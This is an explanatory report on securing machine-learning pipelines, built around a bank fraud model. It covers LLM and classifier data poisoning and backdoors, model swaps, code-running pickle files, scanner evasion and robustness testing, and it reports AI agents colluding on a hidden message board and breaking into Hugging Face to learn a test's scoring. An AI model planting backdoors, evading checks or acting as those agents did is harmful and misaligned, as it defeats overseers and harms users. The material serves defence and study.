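Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, measured the effect of wrong labels that get past a gate. Their pipeline collects new Windows programs and retrains a malware classifier on them. The preliminary study divided 12,500 programs into training data for the classifier, an incoming feed, training data for a filter and a final test set.

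The attacker altered malware without breaking it by adding material from harmless programs. One method added entries to the import table, which lists the functions a program uses from other software, and the other added whole sections. The attacker could not see the defender's classifier, but knew roughly which features it used and tested changes on a substitute classifier. In the main experiment, the altered malware entered the training data labelled "harmless", as if the labelling step had mistaken it for a harmless program.

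| | No poison | 2 import-table injections | 8 import-table and 8 section injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison in training data | 0% | 2.85% | 6.73% |
| Recall (share of malware caught) | 0.947 | 0.860 | 0.931 |
| False-alarm rate | 3.2% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| AUC | 0.9922 | 0.9918 | 0.9922 |
| Decision threshold | 0.597 | 0.794 | 0.700 |

The lightest alteration did the most harm, even with less than half as much poison. It raised the number of malicious programs the classifier missed from 53 to 140 per 1,000. Dolejš and colleagues suggest that slightly altered files lie closer to the classifier's decision boundary. Heavily altered files may also share unusual features, so the classifier could learn to accept them without changing its scores for ordinary malware.

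The AUC hardly moved, so a release test based only on AUC would have passed the poisoned model. AUC depends on how the classifier ranks files, not on the threshold, which rose from 0.597 to 0.794. The threshold probably rose because the defender aimed for a low false-alarm rate, and malware labelled "harmless" counts as a false alarm whenever the classifier gives it a high score. Keeping that rate down requires a higher threshold, and more real malware then falls below it. Part of the recall was therefore lost in exchange for fewer false alarms, and the defender could probably recover much of it by setting the threshold on a small set of trusted files.

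The paper reports that performance stayed stable when the altered malware was correctly labeled, but gives no figures for this comparison. Correct labels do not always protect a model, however. In experiments by Yang, Lie and Papernot, correctly labeled harmless programs were enough to plant a backdoor.

Dolejš and colleagues also tested a filter of three models, which examined a file's byte distribution, its text and libraries, and its structure. A file could enter the training data only if all three agreed on it. The filter removed 95.6% of poisoned files and kept 84.5% of clean data. The structural model alone caught 94.2% of poisoned files.

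However, the 95.6% applies to the most heavily altered files, which had lowered recall by only 1.6 percentage points. The paper describes import-table changes as highly detectable but gives no filter rate for the subtle files that lowered recall by 8.7 points. It is therefore unknown how well the gate would have stopped the more damaging attack.

Losing clean data could also be a problem for the bank. At the same rate, it would discard about 108,000 of each week's 700,000 payments. It would tend to discard unfamiliar cases, such as payments by customers with new habits, because models trained on older data are most likely to disagree about them. The bank retrains every week to learn from those cases.

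### Poison that resembles clean data

Outlier filters look for unusual examples, so they can miss poison that looks more normal than the clean data. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. At a false-alarm rate below 5%, the filter caught at most 2.8% of the poisoned examples, because they were more fluent than the clean ones. A filter for suspiciously fluent text would have separated poisoned from clean examples well on two of the three tasks, but a defender would have to know to look for fluency. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), most of the tested outlier detectors and language-model judges found none of the poison in a dataset that was 2% poisoned.

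In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave the defenders far more help. They instructed a language model to love a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer ordinary questions briefly. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the subject or showed detectable affection for it. The remaining answers looked harmless, such as one that explained an API as "a software intermediary". A second model trained on these answers still acquired the preference, even when that model came from a different company.

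The filters in the main comparison flagged less than 6% of the poisoned answers, roughly the same rate as for clean ones. One filter was a language model that had been given the chosen subject and an exact description of how the attack worked. The same kinds of filter had caught every example of a conventional backdoor. In all, the attack survived 11 defences, although a classifier trained on real samples of the poison stopped it for one of the four subjects.

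Rewriting every answer with another model weakened the poisoning more than Draganov and colleagues suggest when they call the reductions marginal. Averaged over two GPT-4.1 models and four subjects, the poisoned models named the chosen subject as their favourite in 36% of answers after rewriting, compared with 58% when the defender only deleted a random tenth of the data. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

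By default, the attack poisoned every answer in the training set, which is a large practical limitation. Its success depended on the share of answers that were poisoned, and poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. An attacker who can slip in only a few poisoned answers would therefore gain little. The study also included no formal test of whether human reviewers would notice the poisoning.

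Filtering answers one by one works poorly against this attack, but comparing whole datasets might work better. The specially trained classifier identified an answer's source about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five possible sources. That accuracy is too low for judging a single answer, but the difference would be clear over thousands of answers. However, the defender would need a clean version of the dataset for comparison, which is rarely available. Knowing who produced the data may be more useful, and Draganov and colleagues recommend combining this provenance information with dataset-level checks and tests of the finished model.

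### A few hundred documents among millions

Other attacks need very few items. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest experiment of this kind up to then, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, followed by a trigger word and random gibberish. After training with 250 of these documents, models of every size produced gibberish when the trigger appeared and wrote normally otherwise, but 100 documents were not enough to cause this.

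The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet it took no more poisoned documents to backdoor them. At 13 billion parameters, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Clean text probably doesn't weaken the backdoor because it never contains the trigger, so it never contradicts the planted rule. General damage does depend on the share of corrupted data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that a model's performance on clean text worsens steadily as that share grows.

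If clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest training set holds roughly 155 million documents. A filter with a false-alarm rate of 1% would discard 1.5 million harmless ones, too many for people to review, though a developer with plenty of text might accept the loss. The harder requirement is the detection rate. If N poisoned documents enter the gate and the attack fails when no more than k get through, the filter has to catch at least

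1 − k/N

To leave only 100 poisoned documents in the training data, a filter must remove 60% of them if an attacker plants 250, 96% if the attacker plants 2,500, and 99.6% if the attacker plants 25,000. An attacker who expects a good filter can therefore plant more documents.

Drift tests have the opposite problem, because their sensitivity depends on the share. Even if every poisoned document lies outside the normal range, a KS test that compares two sets of M documents needs about

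N > 1.9 · √M

For 155 million documents, the test's limit is about 24,000, nearly 100 times as many as the backdoor needed. The gap widens as training sets grow, because the limit rises with the square root of the number of documents while the number an attacker needs stays the same.

Later experiments suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters, but that 250 is not enough in every case. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 runs in which researchers tried to teach a small existing model to make hidden calls to outside tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced the backdoor, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. Backdoors became common from about 1,000 examples.

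More harmful behaviour seems to require more poisoned data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an AI agent run an attacker's command. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, or roughly 500,000 documents, the backdoor survived all the later training on clean data. With the more effective of two triggers, their largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of prompts. The figure was 1.4% in a single training run with the weaker trigger and only 2,500 poisoned documents. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

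An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the odds of doing this with comments on public web pages. About 3.4% of pages had comment sections, text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the usual quality filters. The combined success rate is 0.13% per page, so getting 250 comments into the training set would take attempts on about 190,000 pages, which automated posting could manage. The filters offered little protection specific to poisoning, since pages with natural comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%. Rewriting the text with another model removed gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims.

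Anthropic says poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker must choose the poison first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. It also argues that attackers' main difficulty is access to the data, not the number of documents. But access isn't always hard to get. Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher placed text in public code repositories that the developers of the language model DeepSeek R1 used for training, which let users bypass the model's safety rules.

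A limit on how many documents each source may contribute caps the number of poisoned documents an attacker can add through one source, no matter how large the training set grows. To get around it, an attacker has to spread the poisoned data across many sources, such as comments on thousands of unrelated websites or, at the bank, purchases on hundreds of separate cards.

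## Checks on software packages and model files

Limits on training data don't help if somebody replaces the finished model. Suppose a thief uses a stolen login to swap the approved fraud model in the bank's model registry for a copy with one extra rule, which gives a low score to any payment whose amount ends in 37 cents and whose merchant has a certain rare code. The copy scores every other payment exactly as the approved model would.

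A drift test on inputs cannot detect the swap, because changing the model doesn't change the payments. A test on outputs has little more to go on. Let f be the approved model, g the swapped one and t the share of payments that carry the trigger. The cumulative curves of their scores then satisfy

|F_g(s) − F_f(s)| ≤ t for every score s

If one payment in 100 ends in 37 cents and one in 1,000 has the merchant code, about one ordinary payment a day contains the trigger by chance. When the thief's friends start making 20 such payments a day, t rises to about 0.0002, a twentieth of the KS alarm threshold of 0.0044. A cruder copy that scored many ordinary payments differently might set off the alarm.

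Fraud labels would eventually reveal a problem. If the model normally catches 140 of 200 frauds a day, missing 20 additional frauds would lower its detection rate from 70% to about 64%. The bank would probably attribute the drop to new fraud tactics and retrain the model. Retraining would replace the swapped file, so a patient thief would do better to tamper with a software package that the training job loads. The package could then add the rule to every new model.

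Comparing hashes catches the swap at once and requires no threshold or allowance for weekends.

### Seven checks between training and live use

The bank can place these checks along the path from the training job to the live service:

1. **Pinned hashes:** the training job installs only packages whose hashes match a stored list.
2. **Component list:** the job lists every package and dataset that went into the model.
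3. **Build record:** the build system records which code, data and machine produced the model file, along with the file's hash.
4. **Signature:** the build system signs the finished files.
5. **File scan:** a scanner looks for dangerous code before anybody loads the file.
6. **Approval:** a second person approves one exact hash for release.
7. **Verification at deployment:** the live server checks the signature and the approved hash before it loads the file.

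### Why a version number is not enough

Many teams pin packages by version number, which is weaker than pinning a hash because an attacker may be able to attach the same number to different code. This happened in March 2026 to Trivy, an open-source tool that scans software for known security flaws. Many projects run Trivy automatically in every build and select a version by its tag, a label that points to one saved state of the code.

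Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, describes the attack in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). In late February, attackers stole a privileged access token from the project's build automation. The Trivy team replaced its credentials on March 1 but missed some. On March 19, the attackers used the access they still had to publish a malicious release and to redirect 76 of the 77 version tags of a component that runs Trivy on GitHub.

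Companies that had asked for an old, trusted version ran the attackers' script instead. The script collected cloud keys, passwords and other secrets from the build machine, then ran the genuine scan, so users saw the results they expected. GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered tags. Aqua Security now advises users to pin the full hash of the code, which nobody can redirect. A signature check could also have helped, because GitHub had signed the original code changes and the attackers' replacements were unsigned.

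The attack spread to other software. PyPI is the main distribution site for Python packages, and its *Incident Report* (2026) traces malicious releases of two packages, litellm and telnyx, to a token exposed through Trivy. Trend Micro attributes these attacks to a group called TeamPCP, which also compromised KICS, another security scanner, on March 23 and again on April 22.

Pinning a hash doesn't protect a bank if the pinned release is itself malicious. Waiting before each update can protect the bank, because a malicious release may be withdrawn in the meantime. The malicious Trivy release, for example, was available for about three hours and 20 minutes. Aqua's commercial product never included it, because the company adopts changes from the open-source version late and only after a security review. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, though, so the bank would need a faster route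 for those.

### Component lists and build records

A component list, often called a software bill of materials (SBOM), speeds up the response to an attack but doesn't block anything by itself. If the bank learns that litellm 1.82.8 was malicious, it can search its lists for every model built with that version. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean explains to other contributors to the Sigstore signing project that such a list can also include training datasets and the foundation model a developer started from.

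The build record describes how the model was made, often in a format called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). For the bank, it would list the version of the training code, the weekly batch of payments, the build machine and the hash of the resulting file. A file that a thief uploads with a stolen registry login has no such record, so a gate that requires one will reject it. If a malicious package altered the model during the Sunday training job, the model would still pass this gate, because the job did produce the file.

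### How model signing works

A model is usually a folder of files. Some hold its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and others hold settings. Signing only the weights would leave the settings unprotected. If one of the files contains the score above which the bank blocks a payment, a thief could raise that score from 0.6 to 0.99 without changing the weights.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a specification called OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS, that covers the whole folder. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how the signing tool computes a hash of each file and lists the hashes and file paths in a manifest. The signer then signs the manifest, and the signature travels with the model in a small separate file. Before loading the model, the bank's server would:

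1. Compute the hash of every file in the folder.
2. Compare the results with the manifest and reject the model if any file has changed, is missing or doesn't belong there.
3. Check the signature on the manifest.
4. Check that the signer is the one the bank expects.

Without the last step, a thief could sign the swapped model with a different key and pass the other three.

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool that signs models of any format and size. OpenSSF lists three ways to sign: an ordinary key pair, a self-signed certificate or Sigstore. Sigstore ties each signature to a login or an automated build job, so the signer doesn't have to guard a long-lived key. It also records each signature in a public log, which a company can watch for signatures it didn't make.

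Some publishers have adopted the specification. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has used it since March 2025 to sign all its own models in its NGC catalogue. A publisher's signature protects only the users who check it. Google (2025) planned to build the tool into training frameworks and model hubs, the websites where developers share models, so that developers could sign and verify models without changing their code. In July 2026, OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* still discussed a fully secured chain as something for the future.

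### Model files that run code

A signature from an unfamiliar publisher is little help in predicting what a file will do when opened. Suppose the bank's data scientists download a language model to tidy up merchants' names. If the file uses pickle, a common Python format, it contains instructions for rebuilding the model, and loading the file runs them. The instructions can import and call almost any function on the machine.

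*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of an attack. One instruction imports the function that runs operating-system commands, and another calls it with a command the attacker has chosen. The command runs during loading, before the model has processed any merchant names.

Safer formats have existed for years, but pickle remains common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular repositories created on the model hub Hugging Face between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle-based files in 9.3% of them. The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

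The safer formats limit what a file can contain or what the loading program will accept:

| Format or loading mode | What the file holds | What loading can run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pickle | Instructions for rebuilding Python objects | Any code |
| PyTorch's weights-only mode | Pickle instructions | Only a short list of permitted operations |
| Safetensors, GGUF | Data in a fixed layout | No code from the file |
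| ONNX | A calculation built from predefined operations | Those operations, plus any the user adds |
| Keras in safe mode, Skops | A text description of Python objects | Trusted objects only, unless the loader has a flaw |

The restrictions have drawbacks. With PyTorch's weights-only mode, the user has to get the model's code separately, and that code can be malicious too. Qin and colleagues report that PickleBall, another restricted loader, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models in its own evaluation.

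Loading a model stored as text can still run code if the loader turns the text into function calls. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) found six previously unknown flaws in Keras and Skops that each let an attacker's code run. Both tools' documentation presents them as safer ways to share whole models. In one attack, a Keras file listed a Python function for running commands as if it were a layer of the neural network, and Keras called the function while loading the file.

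Keras's developers responded by accepting functions only from trusted modules, mostly its own. The researchers then used one of Keras's own functions to switch safe mode off. The third flaw was that Keras silently ignored the safe-mode setting when it loaded files in an older format. The developers of both tools have fixed the reported flaws, but Google's security team told the researchers, "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code."

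The word "safe" seems to affect users' judgment. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. On a scale from 1 to 10, their average comfort with loading a shared Keras model was 4.5 with safe mode off and 7.8 with it on, and the number who worried about code execution fell from 44 to 8. The sample was small and may not represent developers in general.

None of these formats removes a backdoor from the weights. If the thief trains the 37-cent rule into the bank's model, the rule is encoded in ordinary numbers, which Safetensors will store and load correctly.

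### What file scanners miss and wrongly flag

Scanners check a model file for dangerous instructions without loading it. Qin and colleagues tested three existing scanners and their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious pickle-based files. The error rates below cover only the files that each scanner could read.

| Scanner | How it decides | Files it could read | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
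|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | List of forbidden functions | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | Lists of forbidden and permitted functions | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | List of permitted functions | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | Language model judges how the file uses each function | 100% | 0% | 0.7% |

PickleScan's perfect detection rate is misleading because all three older scanners failed to read seven malicious files that hid pickle code in unusual packaging. Machine learning software would have unpacked these files and run the code. A gate should therefore reject any file that its scanner cannot read.

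Scanners that rely on lists of function names raise many false alarms because harmless and malicious files can use the same functions. Python's getattr, for example, looks up part of an object by name. Many image-recognition model files use it to rebuild the model, but an attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function. All three older scanners flagged harmless models that used getattr.

An attacker can also hide which function a file calls. Pickle lets a file refer to a function by a number and look it up in a table. Qin and colleagues built two files that first changed the table so that the number pointed to the function for running commands. ModelScan scanned both files and reported no problem.

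DITTO follows the instructions step by step but records the risky ones without carrying them out. It then keeps only the steps relevant to those instructions and uses a language model to check whether they look like normal model loading. This takes about four seconds per file, compared with a fifth of a second for the other scanners.

DITTO's results depend on which language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano instead of the default, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, while with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no mistakes. An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model. DITTO caught the one attempt that Qin and colleagues describe, but one attempt is too little evidence to rely on.

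The false-alarm rates may be higher than a typical user would see, because Hugging Face had no valid scan result for nearly three-quarters of the harmless files or had wrongly reported them as "unsafe". Even so, at PickleScan's rate, a bank that downloads 200 harmless models a year would have to investigate 57 of them, and its staff might start approving flagged files without looking closely.

Digregorio and colleagues tested the scanners that Hugging Face runs on uploaded files by uploading seven malicious files and four harmless ones. Some of the malicious files exploited flaws the team had already made public. Hugging Face labelled four of the malicious files "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and one scan never finished. The two "Safe" files were in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported, so the label did not mean that a scanner could interpret the file. Hugging Face also labelled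 two of the harmless files "Unsafe" because they contained a type of layer that can hold code. Eleven files are too few to estimate error rates.

### Approval and the check at deployment

After the scan, the bank tests the candidate model, including for hidden behaviour, and somebody decides whether to release it. The approval should record the file's hash, because if it records only "fraud model, version 41", someone can replace the file after the tests and keep the label, much as the attackers did with Trivy's tags. The person who approves the model should also use a different login from the training job, so that one stolen password isn't enough to both create and release a model.

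The live server should repeat the signature check and compare the file with the approved hash each time it loads the model. The file could change after passing an earlier check, and the server might then load it after a restart. Both checks have to come before loading, because a malicious pickle file can run code as it loads. If either check fails, the server should keep the last approved model running.

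Signatures also give users of a model hub a check that doesn't depend on the hub. This became relevant in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI cybersecurity test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

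METR studied the agents' behaviour, and Hugging Face examined the damage to its own systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models and says the company verified that its published packages were clean. A later company summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), says the agents accessed five customer datasets, apparently connected with the test, and that the attack affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or packages. Users have to rely on Hugging Face for these findings, but anyone who downloads a signed model can check it against the publisher's signature.

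The agents got in through a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's data-processing machines run code. The bank should therefore treat outside datasets as cautiously as model files and process them on machines that hold no valuable passwords.

### When a valid signature protects a bad file

A valid signature on a model file, like one on training data, doesn't show that the content is harmless. If the bank trains on the gift-card ring's purchases, its build system will still sign the resulting model, and the signature will pass every later check. The same happens if a malicious package adds the 37-cent rule during training.

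An attacker who controls the signing key or the build system can produce valid signatures for any file. This happened in April 2026 to the Python package elementary-data, which Ars Technica's *Open source package with 1 million monthly downloads stole user credentials* (2026) describes as a tool that helps users monitor performance and anomalies in machine learning systems. The attackers exploited a flaw in the project's automated workflow to gain access to its signing keys. They forged a signed code change and sent the malicious version through the project's legitimate release process, according to an analysis by the security company StepSecurity cited in ITPro's *Compromised open source package pushed malicious Elementary CLI release to developers*.

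The malicious version, 0.23.3, stole cloud keys and other credentials. It was online for about eleven and a half hours, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-3083* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities. The file came from the genuine release process, so a signature check would not have stopped it, and a build record would have correctly listed that process as its source. Users who had pinned the hash of an earlier version were safe, as were those who waited a day before updating. Requiring a second person to approve each release might have prevented the attack, provided the attacker couldn't also use the stolen credentials to give that approval.

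Drift monitors are attractive targets because they need access to the data they watch. If the bank used elementary-data for its daily comparison, the malicious version would run with the monitoring job's access to the payment records. The bank could limit the damage by giving the job a login that can only read the features it compares, and by blocking the job's connections to outside addresses.

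## Robustness tests before release and screening of live requests

A correctly signed model can still be easy to fool. Before anyone approves the fraud model's hash, the bank can attack the model and count how often the attacks succeed. Once the model is live, the bank can screen each payment before the model scores it.

### Attacking a model before release

A robustness test has four steps:

1. Choose the permitted changes. A thief can lower an amount, pick another shop or wait for another time of day, but can't change the card's country of issue.
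2. Run several attacks that search for permitted changes which fool the model.
3. Measure the model's accuracy on the altered cases.
4. Block the release if accuracy falls below a threshold that the bank set in advance.

Suppose the bank holds back 1,000 known frauds, and the candidate model catches 700 of them in their original form but only 420 after the attacks have altered them. If the bank requires a model to keep 80% of its normal performance under attack, the candidate needed to catch 560 of the altered frauds, so it stays in the registry.

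For a model f, test cases x with correct labels y, and changes of at most size ε, the test tries to measure

accuracy under attack = P(f(x′) = y for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε)

where d is a measure of distance between inputs. Trying every x′ is usually impossible, so the test tries only those that its attacks find. The measured accuracy is therefore an upper limit, which a better attack can lower. The bank also has to repeat the test every week, because retraining produces a new model.

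### Adversarial training

A common remedy for a failed test is adversarial training. The training program first alters each example to make the model's error as large as possible, and then trains the model on the altered version. In symbols, it looks for the parameters w that minimise

E[max loss(f_w(x′), y)], with the maximum taken over all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε

Programs usually approximate the maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD changes the input in several small steps, each in a direction that raises the error, and moves the result back to within ε of the original whenever it goes beyond that distance. Each step takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so training with ten PGD steps takes roughly eleven times as much computing as ordinary training.

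Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. A fraud model trained to catch fraud disguised as everyday purchases will tend to flag more genuine purchases.

### A test on pedestrian detection

In the main case study of *SecMLOps*, Zhang and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of these defenses on a system that finds pedestrians in street photographs. They trained it on 2,975 images from German cities and tested it on 500 more. One attack poisoned the training data by moving 10% of the pedestrian labels onto other objects, such as trees and streetlights. Two other attacks altered the test images. The fast gradient sign method does this in a single step, while DeepFool searches for a small change that moves an image across the model's nearest decision boundary.

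The defended system combined adversarial training with mixing patches from different training images, stopping training when results on held-out images no longer improved, and transferring what one model had learned to another. The table gives the average miss rate for pedestrians who were mostly visible and more than 50 pixels tall.

| Attack | No defence | All defences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 11.4% |
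| Poisoned labels | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepFool | 38.4% | 18.1% |
| Poisoned labels and DeepFool | 52.5% | 18.6% |
| Fast gradient sign method and DeepFool | 61.4% | 22.8% |

The defences raised the miss rate by 1.5 percentage points when there was no attack and lowered it by more than 20 points under either image attack. Adversarial training with early stopping accounted for much of the improvement, and in some cases it did as well as the full set of defences or better.

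How much the defense raises the miss rate is less certain. In a separate comparison, the undefended model settled at a miss rate of 11.3% after 290 passes through the training data. A model trained against changes of up to 0.02 settled at 16.4% after 320 passes, and one trained against changes of up to 0.04 settled at 23.7% after 450. The 16.4% is well above the 11.4% in the table for a model trained against changes of the same size, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

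The defended system also took longer to process an image, 47 milliseconds instead of 39. Adversarial training changes a model's weights but not the number of calculations it performs, so most of the delay probably came from the input checks, which took 5 to 8 milliseconds. Nobody would notice an extra 8 milliseconds at a card terminal, but a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 11 centimetres in that time.

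The study's release policy requires a model to keep at least 80% of its baseline performance under both image attacks, at strengths up to 0.03. If performance means the share of pedestrians found, the undefended model would fail and the defended one would pass. But the rule is lenient, because a model that normally misses 10% of pedestrians could miss 28% under attack and still pass. For a rare and costly error, the bank would do better to cap the number of misses directly.

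### How a weak attack makes a model look strong

A high score in a robustness test can come from a strong model or a weak attack. Nwokoye, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks*, tested five models that detect intrusions in networks of connected devices and learn continuously from new traffic. They varied how many of each record's features the attacker could alter, from none to all.

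| Model (Leveraging Bagging, an ensemble of decision trees) | 0% or 5% of features | 10% of features | 100% of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.6% | 83.4% | 83.4% |
| Adversarial training | 99.3% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Adversarial training clearly helped against this attack. However, an attacker allowed to alter every feature did exactly as much damage as one limited to a tenth of them, although the first should have done more.

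This happened because the attack tried one change at a time. It stopped at the first change that caused a wrong answer and discarded those that failed instead of combining them. It therefore never altered more than one feature per record, whatever the budget. A 5% budget didn't allow even one change, so accuracy didn't fall.

Nwokoye and colleagues acknowledge that the plateau reflects a limited search and doesn't prove that the models resist attacks on several features. They also ran the test on records from the models' training data, which probably made the results look better.

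The bank's model might block a €900 payment to a jeweller at three in the morning. It might still block the payment if the thief changes only the amount, only the shop or only the hour, but approve it if all three change, to €250 at a supermarket at noon. A test that tries one change at a time would miss this evasion, which a thief could find by making ordinary purchases.

The bank can check the attack by removing all limits on it. An unlimited attack can turn any fraud into an exact copy of a genuine payment, so the share of frauds caught should fall almost to zero. If it doesn't, the attack's search is too weak to give a useful test of robustness.

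Adversarial training also affected the drift detectors that tracked these models' errors. For the model in the table, EDDM's alarms fell from 10 to 7, while DDM's rose. The adversarially trained version had lower and less steady accuracy as the data arrived, so the drop in EDDM alarms didn't reflect better performance. A bank that changes its training method should therefore recheck its drift thresholds before comparing alarm counts.

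### Defences that interfere with each other

A defence that passes a test on its own may weaken another defence. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) surveyed 35 published defences and found no public code for 11 of them. They reproduced 14 of the 20 image defences with official code, fitted 11 tools into a common pipeline and ran more than 700 combinations. They counted a change of more than 2% in any measure as interference.

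Adversarial training interfered with watermarks, which are hidden marks that let a company prove it owns a model, and with differential privacy, which adds noise to protect the people in the training data. It also conflicted with a defence that removes backdoors after training. But removing outliers from the data before training improved both the outlier measure and the model's robustness.

When a pipeline also included adversarial training, removing outliers before adding a watermark gave better results than the reverse order. The outlier filter may have removed some of the watermark's unusual training examples when it ran second, but the study didn't establish the cause.

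Sharma and colleagues found that defences acting before or during training interfered with others in more than 95% of combinations, but they counted improvements as interference too. They used only CIFAR-10 photographs and one small neural network, so the particular conflicts may not carry over to fraud models. The bank still has good reason to test the finished model with all its defences in place, in the order the pipeline applies them.

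### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Robustness tests are a poor way to look for backdoors. A test on a full day's ordinary payments would include the 37-cent trigger only about once. A search for small changes to the input might find the trigger, and researchers have built tools to do this. But a malicious trainer can build a backdoor that no such search will find in a reasonable time.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan model. The company secretly adds a backdoor based on digital signatures. A customer who pays the company learns which minor details to change, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves the loan. Only someone with the secret key can work out the right changes for a new application.

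Anyone who discovers the 37-cent trigger can reuse it. The signature-based trigger differs for each input, so even a tester who had seen several altered applications couldn't construct another. A tester who can query both the original and the altered model can't feasibly find an input on which they differ. The altered model therefore performs as well as the original on ordinary data.

This result has four main assumptions:

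- The trainer is malicious and controls how the model is made.
- The tester can query the model but not examine its internal workings.
- The tester has realistic limits on computing power.
- The signature scheme is secure, as cryptographers generally believe of the standard ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, for two simple kinds of model, a backdoor can stay undetectable even if the tester has the complete model and its training data. The trainer follows the normal procedure on honest data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. These proofs depend on other mathematical problems that researchers believe to be hard, and they don't show that a backdoor can escape a full inspection in every kind of model.

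To guard against tampered random numbers, a client could supply its own and require proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. Such proofs take the trainer much more work than the training itself, and they don't suit a client who also relies on the trainer to choose the method. The signature-based backdoor can survive a little further training of the delivered model. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor, but only if the client knows roughly how large the attacker's alterations are.

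An attacker who can only poison data has less power. In October 2026, Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that the cryptographic limit doesn't apply if information about the trigger reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples. Let S be the attacker's labelled sample, Train the training procedure, and B a check of whether the backdoor fires on input x. Then

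h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is itself a program that recognises the trigger. If the model could learn the trigger from S, a defender with an equally large sample from the same source could repeat the training and learn it too. If the trigger is too hard to learn, the poisoning fails. Kaneko found the same pattern in experiments with four language models, where no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

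The proof assumes that the defender has full access to the model and has labelled examples with and without the trigger. The bank won't have such examples before release, but might collect them while investigating a fraud. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who design the training inputs around a secret key or write the backdoor directly into the weights. Neither a robustness test nor a scan of the model file can rule out a backdoor, so if the model comes from an outside supplier, the bank has to control how the supplier trains it.

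### The first checks on a live payment

Suppose the approved model is running and a request arrives for a €240 online purchase from an electronics shop. Before the model scores it, the bank can check the sender's identity, the rate of requests, the format of the data, the payment itself and the card's recent history.

The identity check confirms that the request comes from a known payment processor and that the card details match an account. It stops forged requests, but a thief with a stolen card and its security code can still pass the check unless the bank also asks for something only the owner has, such as a registered phone.

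A rate limit caps the number of requests from one sender or card, which is effective against attacks that need many attempts. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019), an attack on an image classifier took an average of 14,720 queries to produce one successful image. With a limit of 20 payments a day per card, a thief with one card would need two years to make that many attempts, but a thief with 100 cards would need about a week. Zhang and colleagues also require rate limits to protect against model copying.

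Format and range checks apply the same kind of rules as the schema check on training data. They take little compute and rarely stop a valid payment. They can also reject impossible inputs that an attacker might use to probe the model. The €240 purchase passes all of these checks, and so would any well-planned fraud.

### Judging one input by itself

Next, a detector looks for signs that somebody has altered the payment to fool the model. Batch tests such as USAD can't work here, because the bank has to check each payment before approving it.

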